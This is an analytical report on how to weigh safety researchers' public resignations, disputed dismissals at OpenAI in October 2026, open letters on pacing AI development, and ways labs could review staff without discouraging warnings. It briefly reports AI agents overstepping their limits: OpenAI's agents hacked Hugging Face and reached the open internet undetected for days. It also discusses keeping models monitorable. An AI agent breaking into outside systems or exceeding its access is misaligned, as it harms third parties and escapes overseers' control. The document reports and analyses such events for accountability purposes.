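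The listed signatories of Pacing the Frontier (2026) include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, so an engineer at either company who signed it was publicly agreeing with her employer. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

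Even if OpenAI had wanted to punish its signers, it would have had to punish hundreds of employees, including its chief scientist. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count from the evening of 28 July:

| Company | Signers | Staff listed on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

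These percentages don't measure how many people were worried. The staff totals are rough and include many people who don't work on models. Someone might not have signed because they hadn't seen the statement, distrusted the US government or thought the wording too weak. Anthropic's higher share could mean that its staff were more worried, that they felt freer to speak, or that they noticed their chief executive's name at the top.

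The statement's wording is also a poor guide to what any one signer believed, because people with quite different views could sign it. thezvi praised the drafters for going about as far as they could without losing signatures, and noted that they asked for preparation rather than an immediate slowdown. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, complained that "emerging risks" could mean anything from today's hacking incidents to the end of humanity.

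Some signers added personal comments, which are more revealing. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment preparedness at OpenAI, worried that efforts to reduce the risks might not keep up with new models. Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. That goes well beyond the shared text and OpenAI's endorsement of it. Because Carroll wrote this under their own name while working on safety at OpenAI, it is evidence against general silence there, at least about the pace of the industry. The comment predates OpenAI's disputed dismissals of October 2026, so it can't show how free staff have felt to speak since.

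Other letters came closer to dissent because the signers asked their own employers for something the leaders might not want to do. In the winter of 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged their leaders to refuse the Pentagon permission to use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight (Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*). In April, over 600 Google employees, including Turner, asked the company's chief executive to turn down classified AI contracts.

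| Letter | Whom the signers wanted to act | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|
| Right to Warn | Their current or former employers | OpenAI defended its record |
| We Will Not Be Divided | Their own leaders | OpenAI signed a deal that it said kept the limits, and Google signed later |
| Google staff letter, April 2026 | Google's chief executive | Google signed the deal |
| Pacing the Frontier | The US government | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter |

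*Pacing the Frontier* had far more signatures than *Right to Warn*, but researchers who signed *Right to Warn*, the earlier letter, took a much greater risk. None of the four concerned a decision to release a particular model. A letter from ten employees asking their lab to delay a model it had already announced would be better evidence of whether staff can object to a launch.

### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who agreed with him

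On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He was a pretraining researcher, so he worked on the first and largest stage of building a model, not on a safety team. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he accused both of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that could improve itself.

He wrote that OpenAI's staff hadn't fully absorbed how much was at stake. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, his criticism of Anthropic was that its staff understood the danger but felt they had to beat rivals they expected to be less responsible. He thought both companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but he did not claim it was fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are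 gambling with our lives*.

Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he expected the pressure to race would eventually force it to cut corners. People who cite his resignation as proof that Anthropic was already releasing unsafe models claim more than he did. He had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, but there seems to be no public account of him taking his concerns to a manager.

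He had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested, so it is hard to argue that he was promoting the company before its listing. He still held shares in OpenAI, which might gain from damage to a rival, but he criticised OpenAI just as harshly. However, four months is a short time to learn how a company makes decisions.

Three researchers who still worked at Anthropic supported parts of what Coxon had written. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was correct and that staff really believed AI could kill everyone. He put the chance above 10% within the next decade, and added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on oversight, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers had only "methods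 that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He also said that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. Lichtenberg reports that Joe Benton, a safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

They confirmed that people at Anthropic held these fears and that the technical problem was unsolved. Hubinger's remark that the company was trying its best is hard to reconcile with Coxon's charge that it wasn't acting responsibly. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Hubinger also stressed that the risk from current models was low. He was worried about future systems, not a particular launch.

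It still matters that they spoke, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and "we have no plan" could have put off investors. A lab that punished all public criticism would probably not have seen three such statements within days. But at least two of the three led teams, and Anthropic's chief executive had been warning about the same danger for years. Their example is therefore weaker evidence about whether a new hire could tell her manager that a particular risk report was wrong.

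According to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, Anthropic didn't respond at first. It then told City AM that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and supported a lawful way for companies to pace their releases together. Anthropic could have better safeguards than its competitors and Coxon could still be right that the whole race was unsafe. By supporting joint pacing, Anthropic came close to accepting his point that no company could easily slow down alone.

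### What followed

Coxon's post reached more than 100 million views within days, compared with about 1 million for Sharma's in its first 48 hours. Lichtenberg attributes the difference partly to the public mood, as opposition to data centres had grown sharply during 2026. He also cites research on "availability cascades", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep encountering it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one. Leike's post is much less famous, but it is arguably better evidence about how a lab treated safety work, because he had led a safety team and complained about a specific shortage.

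Rozen reported for Reuters that lawmakers reacted more broadly than they had to earlier warnings from staff. Within days of the resignation, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had all said that AI development needed to slow down, according to *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026). It would be a mistake to credit Coxon with changing their minds, because Amodei had signed the July letter and Altman had talked about the need for pacing that same week.

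On 5 October Coxon testified voluntarily to the New York City Council. Turner and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, testified remotely under subpoena. Coxon told the council that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path. He also said that the labs leave most of their coding to AI and that employees review the results less closely than they once did (Stan, 2026, *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*).

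Anthropic had already confirmed part of this in June, when it disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. That figure doesn't show whether staff check the code carefully. A lab could find out by planting harmless errors in a sample of code and counting how many its reviewers catch.

Kokotajlo told the council that OpenAI took days to discover that its agents had reached the open internet. He left the company in 2024, two years before the incident, so he wasn't speaking from direct experience. The claim needs support from OpenAI's own records or from someone who was there.

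Current employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta also appeared at the hearing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had agreed to attend after the council's speaker warned that they might face subpoenas, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). The employees represented their companies, so what they said is evidence of company policy, not of how freely staff can speak.

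Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, declined to put a number on the risk of catastrophe, but said the company shouldn't train models unless it could make "an extremely strong case" that it could keep them under human control. That answer could still be useful inside the lab, because an OpenAI researcher who thinks the case for a model is weak can now quote it to her manager.

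### Who leaves and who stays

People who resign in protest tend to be more worried than their colleagues, or more able to afford leaving, or both, so they are not a random sample of a lab's staff. Some people who object leave quietly because they want another job in the industry. A few who leave for ordinary reasons may say they left on principle because it is more flattering.

The number of public resignations is a poor measure of how many people object. Imagine two labs with 200 safety researchers each. At one, 10 researchers seriously object to how the lab handles risk, and each has a 20% chance of resigning publicly in a given year. At the other, 80 object, but they have more to lose, so each has only a 2.5% chance. Both labs can expect two public resignations a year, even though eight times as many people object at the second.

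A lab may have no public resignations because its staff are content or because they are afraid. If the most worried researchers leave, a survey the following year may show more confidence in leadership even though the lab has changed nothing.

The number of public resignations also depends on the size of the company. If only one employee in a thousand resigned with a public warning each year, a company with Anthropic's 5,567 listed staff would still have five or six such resignations a year. One resignation can't establish that a view is common, but the person who resigns can reveal a fact that nobody else had disclosed.

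### How to weigh a departure

Suppose the researcher who tested a model on industrial control systems resigns a month after its release and writes that the lab ignored her warning. A journalist, a regulator or a member of the lab's board could take the following steps.

1. Find the specific claim. "They ignored me" is too vague to check. "The report rated the danger as low although the model got novices past the stated point in a fifth of the runs" is either true or false. Her account may also mix things she saw with things colleagues told her and things she expects to happen, and each needs different evidence.
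2. Look for earlier internal voice. A dated message to her manager from before the release would show that somebody had the chance to act. If no message is public, she may have kept quiet, but a confidentiality agreement may also prevent her from publishing it. The board can ask to see it.
3. List her interests on both sides. She may have given up unvested shares, or she may be joining a competitor, raising money for a nonprofit or writing a book. Her former managers have interests too, especially if they signed the report.
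4. Look for independent corroboration. A colleague who ran separate tests and got similar results adds a lot. Ten colleagues who read her post and agree with it add much less, and the number of views adds nothing.
5. Compare the company's response with the claim. The company may deny it, admit it or talk about something else. If it replies that it takes safety seriously, it hasn't said what happened in those test runs. Companies sometimes have legal reasons not to discuss a former employee, but those reasons rarely prevent them from correcting a statement about a model.

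Readers should check a claim before they consider the motives of the person making it, though people often begin with motives. If the logs show that novices succeeded in a fifth of the runs, it makes little difference whether she has a book contract. Her interests matter most when readers have only her word for the claim.

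## How to judge a disputed dismissal

A researcher who resigns chooses when to leave and gives the reason, but after a dismissal the lab and the researcher both give reasons, and both have an interest in being believed. Outsiders rarely see enough to be sure who is right, but some facts about a dismissal are more informative than either side's statement.

### Why a breach and a pretext look alike

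Safety researchers handle some of a lab's most valuable secrets, including unreleased models, details of training and the ways safeguards fail. Many of them also talk to outsiders as part of the job. Sending a document to an outside group would be unusual for an ordinary engineer, but a researcher who works with outside assessors may do it every week, so whether she broke a rule depends on what the document contained. The lab can't publish that without giving away the secret, so its statement will be much the same whether it caught a real leak or wanted an excuse to dismiss her.

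Both motives can also be present. A manager who is tired of a researcher's objections may discover that she really did forward a confidential file. It then helps to ask whether the lab would have dismissed someone who had sent the same file but had never objected to anything. (How much of this an employee has to prove in court depends on the law she sues under.)

### The dismissals of October 2026

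Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face that July. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit AI risk evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the case involved sharing confidential information with an outside organisation that evaluates models.

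The three gave their own accounts a week later, in posts on X and in a joint letter.

In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Forlini (2026) reports that Korbak said OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. The only reason he heard was the way he had communicated with METR, and he said communicating with METR was his job. He said OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing.

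**Balesni** was working with other companies on commitments to keep models "monitorable", meaning that people can follow a model's reasoning well enough to notice if it plans something harmful. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI accused him on his exit call of "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied. According to the letter, board members and senior executives knew about his work, he checked in with his managers, and he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

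Wang said that OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. The company had given her access to the executive's inbox for recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but the department didn't, and the executive's messages kept appearing among her own. When she opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. They denied leaking the information behind an article in The Information about less monitorable designs for new models, and argued that the article had damaged their work. They wanted OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside auditors inside the company, to avoid developments that make models harder to monitor, and to let its safety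 researchers keep talking openly with outside ones. They also asked it to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups.

OpenAI says the three broke its rules on handling information. It told NPR that they had violated policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. In a public statement on 9 October, it said its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had disclosed, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). The company said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It praised the three for their willingness to challenge ideas, and a research leader "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations in an internal memo.

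A company can agree with an employee's opinions about safety and still dismiss them for mishandling its secrets. METR, which may know what Korbak told it, declined to comment on the dismissals.

### Timing

A dismissal soon after an objection deserves some suspicion, but how much depends on how many other people were objecting. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that a dismissal was retaliation for public criticism. If only 5% of the researcher's colleagues had criticised the lab in public that month, learning that she was one of them should raise the figure to about 90%. If 60% of them had, it should rise to only 42%. (This assumes that critics are no more likely than others to break the rules.)

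The main events before the October dismissals were:

- **July:** OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face.
- **Late August:** METR published its report on the incident.
- **1 September:** The Information published its article.
- **10 September:** Balesni wrote that he saw a greater than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans.
- **11 September:** Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so.
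- **12 September:** Sam Altman promised to give outside evaluators more access.
- **About 1 October:** OpenAI dismissed the three.

Wang had also warned in September about the speed of AI development. Three weeks between a public criticism and a dismissal is short enough to be suspicious. But many people at the labs were speaking out in September 2026, so three outspoken safety researchers weren't unusual. The dates also fit OpenAI's account, because the leak to The Information would have given any company a reason to check its employees' communications. OpenAI hasn't publicly explained what prompted its investigation.

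### Whether a clear written rule existed

A rule is clear enough if a careful employee could have read it beforehand and known that her action would break it. A general ban on sharing confidential information may not meet that standard for someone whose job is to share some of it.

OpenAI says its policies are clear. But it didn't directly answer TechCrunch's questions about which ones the researchers broke, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), an article on a small news site. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was developing its policies during the work. They claim Korbak followed the rules "as they then stood", which leaves open whether the rules changed while he was working.

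The research leader's memo is slightly awkward for OpenAI. The letter included a request for clearer rules on working with outside groups, and in the memo the leader agreed with the letter's recommendations. If that agreement covered the request, the old rules may not have been so clear. But the leader may have been agreeing only with the three main headings.

Wang's case is different because nobody needs a written policy to know they shouldn't read an executive's private messages. The dispute is about what she did. Opening one email by accident and reporting it is hardly misconduct, but searching the inbox for weeks would be. OpenAI hasn't said publicly which of these it found.

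### How the lab treated others who did the same

If ten people sent similar material to outside groups, the criticism probably mattered if the lab dismissed only the two who had criticised it, and probably didn't if the lab dismissed all ten. Even when the employee admits the breach, this comparison can show better than any other test whether the lab dismissed them for the breach or for the criticism.

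The comparison should include people the lab never investigated. Suppose 20 people on a team of 100 have broken a rule about confidential information, including two of the team's 10 known critics. If the lab reads only the critics' messages, it will find those two breaches and miss the other 18. The two people it dismisses did break the rule, but they would have kept their jobs if they had kept quiet. A reviewer therefore needs to know why the lab began reading the dismissed person's messages.

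There is almost no public evidence of this kind about the October dismissals. Korbak and colleagues wrote that their conduct was normal at OpenAI until the previous month, which implies that other employees had done similar things and kept their jobs. They gave no examples, but naming those employees could have put them at risk. By the three researchers' count, 394 OpenAI employees signed the July letter on pacing AI development, and there is no sign that the company punished them for it. This only weakly supports OpenAI's side, because the company had endorsed the letter.

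### Whether the reasons were written and consistent

An employer with a weak reason for a dismissal may switch to another reason when challenged. Written reasons make the switch easier to spot, so an employer confident of its case loses little by giving them.

OpenAI's public reason has been fairly consistent, which counts in its favour. On 1 October it told reporters that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. A week later it repeated that reason and also alleged a "pattern of misconduct", which broadened the accusation without replacing it.

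The reasons OpenAI gave the three are less consistent if they have described them accurately. Korbak heard about METR, Balesni about outside groups in general and Wang about an email inbox. Forlini found that OpenAI didn't publicly link the dismissals to its communication with METR. The company also told TechCrunch that the violations concerned "research information", which doesn't obviously describe an executive's email. It says the three broke policies more than once, but it isn't clear whether each of them did or whether it is counting all three together.

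A company has good reasons not to publish the details of a dismissal, such as protecting secrets, its former employees' privacy and its position in any lawsuit. Those reasons don't explain withholding the details from the people it dismissed, who already know any secrets they are accused of mishandling. The company might want to protect a witness or its way of detecting leaks, but it could usually still tell them what they are accused of doing and when. OpenAI doesn't seem to have publicly confirmed or denied that it gave Korbak nothing in writing.

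### Who investigated, and whether the three could answer

If a researcher has criticised a manager, an investigator who reports to that manager has a reason to find something against the researcher. OpenAI has called its investigation thorough but has not said publicly who ran it, who made the final decision, or whether the three had disagreed with any of them. As of 11 October, Bot Mutiny had found no report of an outside review.

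The safety bodies that received the letter could order a review. Balesni says he discussed his work with board members, and any board member who did so is a witness and shouldn't also judge the case.

The accused person also needs to hear the allegation while their answer can still change the decision. Korbak and colleagues wrote that people at OpenAI were spreading a rumour about a shared board-level memo, and that the company had never raised it with them. That left them no chance to explain the memo if it was part of the reason for their dismissal, and nothing official to answer if it was only gossip. The public doesn't know whether investigators interviewed any of the three before the decision.

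A lab that suspects an employee of leaking has to cut off her access immediately, but it can keep paying her and give her a few days to answer a written allegation before it decides whether to dismiss her.

There is better evidence that OpenAI handled these dismissals badly than that it retaliated, though even the evidence of bad handling comes mostly from the people it dismissed.

### What happened next

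The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR or give outside auditors much less access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot programme with METR and three other organisations, including Apollo Research, where Balesni had been a founding member.

The fear about METR has therefore been wrong so far, but the fear about access was more accurate. Many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of Altman's promise in September, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that OpenAI was retreating from that promise.

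Hiring METR again makes it less likely that OpenAI dismissed the three to escape outside scrutiny. It is weaker evidence of whether the company wanted to get rid of employees who had become too independent. OpenAI also had another reason to keep METR, because the letter had drawn so much attention to the group that dropping it would have looked terrible.

By early December, none of the three appeared to have filed a legal claim. That isn't evidence that they accept OpenAI's account, because lawsuits are slow and expensive, and settlements can be private. There also seemed to be no public sign that OpenAI had withdrawn its accusations or that its safety bodies had ordered a review.

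### Earlier cases

**Timnit Gebru** co-led Google's team on AI ethics until December 2020. Managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take the Google authors' names off it. She wrote that she would remove her name if Google met certain conditions, and that otherwise she would agree on a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, and it ended her employment at once because of an email in which she had criticised its diversity efforts to colleagues. Gebru said that she hadn't resigned and that Google had fired her.

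Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that Timnit Gebru and her co-authors had submitted their paper for review a day before the deadline instead of two weeks, and that it ignored relevant work. There was a rule, but people disputed whether Google applied it evenly. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, wrote that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for how well they covered earlier research. Google investigated Gebru's departure internally and changed its procedures for sensitive exits in February 2021, but didn't publish the findings. Outsiders know more about this case than most because many of the emails became public, but they still disagree about whether she resigned.

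In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed **Leopold Aschenbrenner**, who worked on its superalignment team, and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* relays a report that the dismissals followed an internal power struggle, and that Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Altman. According to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Researchers*, the dismissals came after an internal investigation, but it wasn't clear what the two had allegedly leaked.

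Aschenbrenner later said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak and had shared it with board members. Separately, he said, he had sent a brainstorming document to outside researchers for comments, which he described as normal practice. By his account, OpenAI dismissed him about six months after he sent the document and gave it as the main reason. But *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn* quotes him saying that someone at the company told him the security memo was why "this is a firing and not a warning". OpenAI told the New York Times that July that the concerns he raised hadn't led to his departure, and that it disagreed with many of his claims about its security.

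If Aschenbrenner remembers that remark correctly, OpenAI had mixed motives, because it would have punished him less for sharing the document if he hadn't written the memo. He admits sharing the document, but nobody else has publicly confirmed the remark. The six-month gap is also ambiguous, since OpenAI may have waited for an excuse or may have learned about the document late.

**Ryan Beiermeister** led the OpenAI team that wrote the rules for how people may use its products. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed her after she opposed a planned release of erotic content in ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex, and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She called the allegation "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees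 this week*.

An investigator can examine an accusation of discrimination without seeing any research secrets. The investigator should compare the dismissal with how OpenAI treated other managers after similar complaints, including managers who supported the release. A colleague's complaint may deserve privacy, though, and neither side has published enough for outsiders to decide whether the accusation was true.

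A lawsuit can bring out more evidence because, if it goes ahead, the court can order both sides to hand over documents. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's AI company xAI, is suing it in California. Kim says he complained repeatedly to supervisors about the safety of the company's chatbot, and that xAI dismissed him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety issues to its leaders. These are only allegations so far.

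### What would settle the October dispute

The public record can't establish what the three shared, whether a rule clearly prohibited it, or why OpenAI chose dismissal over a warning. Most of the missing evidence probably exists in writing:

| Disputed point | What a reviewer would need | Who should have it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Wang opened one email by accident | Her requests to IT, the inbox's access log and her message to the executive | OpenAI |
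| What Korbak told METR | Their messages and OpenAI's instructions to him | OpenAI and METR |
| Whether Balesni had approval | The material he shared, and replies from his managers, executives and board members | OpenAI and the recipients |
| Whether the rules were clear | Dated versions of the policies and any exceptions for the investigation | OpenAI |
| Whether others got the same penalty | An anonymised list of similar breaches and what happened to each person | OpenAI |
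| Why OpenAI investigated these three | The request that opened the investigation, its final report and messages among those who decided | OpenAI and any outside lawyers |

Wang's account would be the easiest to check, because it depends on a few timestamps in the log. A reviewer could check them in an afternoon and publish the result without revealing any research. If the log contradicted her, OpenAI's account of the other two would also become more believable. If it supported her, the company would have to explain what else she had done.

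The list of similar breaches would be the best evidence of motive. People rarely write down that they want to silence someone, but a lab that gave seven people a warning for the same breach would have to explain why it dismissed the eighth. METR's copies of Korbak's messages would also be valuable because OpenAI doesn't control them. But METR needs OpenAI's permission to keep working there, which gives it a reason to stay out of the dispute.

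### Whether colleagues fall silent

A justified dismissal can still have a chilling effect on a whole department if staff can't tell which rule the person broke. A retaliatory dismissal may have no such effect if nobody hears about it.

Suppose a researcher sends 20 messages a month to outside assessors. After a colleague's dismissal, she thinks each message has a 0.5% chance of breaking a rule that nobody has explained to her. That gives her an almost 10% chance of breaking a rule each month. Sending only five messages would reduce it to about 2.5%, but one of the other 15 might have been a warning that her lab's draft risk rating was too low. If the lab told her exactly what she couldn't share, she could send all 20 without worrying.

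Korbak and two others wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak and to work in ways that used to be normal. That is plausible, but the three had already left OpenAI, so they relied on what others told them, and they had an interest in showing that the company had done harm. Nobody has published a survey or any figures on this. OpenAI's staff could all see, however, that Korbak had publicly praised his freedom to criticise the company and had lost his job three weeks later. Some of them may conclude that criticism is risky, even if OpenAI dismissed him for an unrelated reason.

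OpenAI could look for a chilling effect in its own records. If written objections to draft risk reports fell after 1 October in the teams that knew the three, but not in other teams, that would be fairly strong evidence of one, because no confidentiality rule should make researchers less willing to disagree with their own managers. A drop in messages to outside assessors wouldn't prove much, since the company may have wanted staff to be more careful with secrets.

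The November programme gives staff slightly more certainty about their discussions with assessors, which OpenAI's protocols cover. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo Research has said it can't publish information from those discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. That may reassure employees who fear causing a leak, but discourage those who want the public to hear about a problem.

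In its memo, OpenAI told staff what it had not dismissed the three for, but staff also need to know what they can still safely do. After any such dismissal, a lab could say something like this: "We dismissed someone for sending unreleased training details to a person outside the approved group. You can still discuss test results with the assessors on this list, and you never need permission to object to a launch." This reveals no secrets and names no one, although colleagues will probably guess who it was. If the lab can't describe the rule even this broadly, its staff have good reason to wonder whether the rule existed.

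## How to review researchers without punishing warnings

Dismissals are rare, but a lab reviews every researcher once or twice a year, so reviews can discourage warnings far more often than dismissals can. No frontier lab appears to have published a review process designed to prevent this. Most evidence on possible remedies comes from theory, laboratory experiments and other industries.

### Written estimates before leaders speak

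The easiest change is to have everyone who worked on the tests write down a dated probability estimate before the manager or anyone more senior gives an opinion. In the yes-man model, a researcher who can't tell what her manager thinks does best by reporting her own evidence. These estimates need names, unlike the anonymous ones a lab might use to measure silence, because a reviewer can't credit an unknown person.

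Anthropic has tried something similar. For its February 2026 risk report, it surveyed 16 staff about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The company relied mainly on their answers to conclude that the model couldn't automate AI research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults in the survey:

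- The lowest available answer was "<50% chance", so people who thought 1% and people who thought 45% had to choose the same option.
- The title and wording suggested that the aim was to rule the danger out.
- Five people first gave answers that implied more risk, and Anthropic sent messages to those five to clarify what they meant.

Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no".

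METR had no reason to think that the follow-ups put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of them. It also agreed, largely because of evidence from outside the report, that the risk was very low. Still, a lab that questions only the people who gave alarming answers will find only the mistakes that made the risk look too high. The lab should instead question everyone, or a random sample, and keep each first answer next to the revised one. METR recommended letting people give any percentage, or at least adding an option such as "<1%".

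Written estimates fail if people learn the manager's opinion before they write. A lab would then see the supposedly independent estimates cluster around the manager's, especially in teams whose managers discuss the answer early.

### Who speaks first

The team still has to discuss its estimates, and an old rule, which the Talmud applied to judges in capital cases, has the most junior people speak first. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2001), in *Information aggregation in debate*, worked out when this helps. In their model, experts answer a yes-or-no question in turn, and "senior" means having more accurate evidence. As in the earlier herding example, experts may copy previous speakers to protect their reputations, so if the most senior expert speaks first, the others may add nothing.

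Letting juniors speak first often avoids this, but not always. In one of Ottaviani and Sørensen's examples, four experts have evidence that is right about 63%, 64%, 74% and 83% of the time. Suppose they are discussing whether a model is dangerous and initially put the chance at 50%. The three weaker experts have found evidence of danger and the strongest has not. The table shows the chance of danger that a listener should infer after each expert speaks.

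| Turn | Weakest to strongest | Strongest moved to third |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 75% | 37.5% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 62.5% |

In the first order, the third speaker would say "dangerous" whatever the tests had found, because two people have already said it, so listeners learn nothing from that turn. The strongest expert then tips the group towards "safe". In the other order, the strongest expert's disagreement reopens the question, so the last speaker's evidence counts and the group reaches the answer that all the evidence supports. With five experts of nearly equal ability, no order reveals all the useful information. A master's thesis, *Information aggregation and the order of speech*, even finds that in its two-expert model seniors should generally speak first, and that letting the experts choose when to speak works better still.

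If everyone starts at 50%, the experts can avoid the problem by answering simultaneously. But a safety team usually starts out thinking that a model is probably safe. If it puts the chance of danger at 10%, a warning from a test that is right 80% of the time raises that chance to only 31%. If the lab judges a researcher by her verdict, she would then write "safe" even on a secret ballot, which is another reason to ask for probabilities.

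In a lab, too, the person who ran the tests may be both the most junior and the best informed. Colleagues may defer to her if she speaks first, but that does less harm than deferring to a manager who hasn't looked at the runs. A sensible procedure is to read out the written probabilities, discuss them, and have whoever rates the others' performance speak last. If people's spoken opinions are regularly closer to the manager's than their written ones were, the speaking order isn't protecting them from the manager's influence.

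### Scoring the claims that someone can check

A lab can compare dated probabilities with what later happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. If the true chance of the event is q, a forecaster who says p can expect a score of

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

Nobody can reduce the first term, which comes from luck. The second is smallest when p equals q, so a forecaster does best by giving her honest estimate.

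But the score is slow to separate good forecasters from bad ones. Suppose an event happens 10% of the time. Someone who always says 10% can expect a score of 0.0900, and someone who always says 5% can expect 0.0925. The expected gap is 0.0025, but the difference between their scores on a single forecast has a standard deviation of 0.03. Over n independent forecasts, the standard error of the average difference is 0.03/√n, so the expected gap equals two standard errors when √n is 24, or n is 576. (Even then, the observed gap would be smaller than two standard errors about half the time.) At one forecast per launch, a lab that launches four models a year would need 144 years to make that many forecasts.

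The general formula is n = 16q(1 − q)/(p − q)², which gives:

| True rate | Mistaken forecast | Forecasts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 100 |
| 10% | 5% | 576 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 6,336 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | about 64,000 |

Scoring is therefore useless for catastrophes, but it can work for frequent forecasts that someone can check, such as whether a second team will reproduce a result, how a new model will do on a test, or whether users will report more than 20 ways around a safeguard in the first month. If a researcher makes 100 such forecasts a year, any serious errors will show up fairly soon.

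Forecasting tournaments show the same divide between predictions that can be scored soon and those that can't. In the Good Judgment Project, which began in 2011, Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and their colleagues had thousands of volunteers forecast world events, mostly over periods of a year or less. Brief training and working in teams improved the volunteers' Brier scores. In 2022, participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast much rarer and more distant events. After months of debate, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median top forecaster gave 0.38%. Scoring these forecasts can't settle the disagreement in time to be useful.

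Researchers can also game the score. They can improve their average by answering easy questions, so everyone has to answer the same ones. A prize for the single best score encourages extreme forecasts, because a lucky bold guess is more likely to win than a careful estimate. Reviewers can detect the first problem by checking whether someone's good scores come mainly from questions with obvious answers, and the second by checking whether events she calls 95% likely happen only, say, 80% of the time.

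### Judging the method apart from the conclusion

When nobody can check whether a claim is correct, a lab can still rate how the researcher reached it. METR's review of Anthropic's report is a useful model. METR judged separately whether Anthropic presented the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supported each claim, and whether METR agreed with the claim. METR agreed with the central claim that the catastrophic risk was very low, but found significant problems with the reasoning. A lab could use the same three criteria in performance reviews and count only the first two towards the rating.

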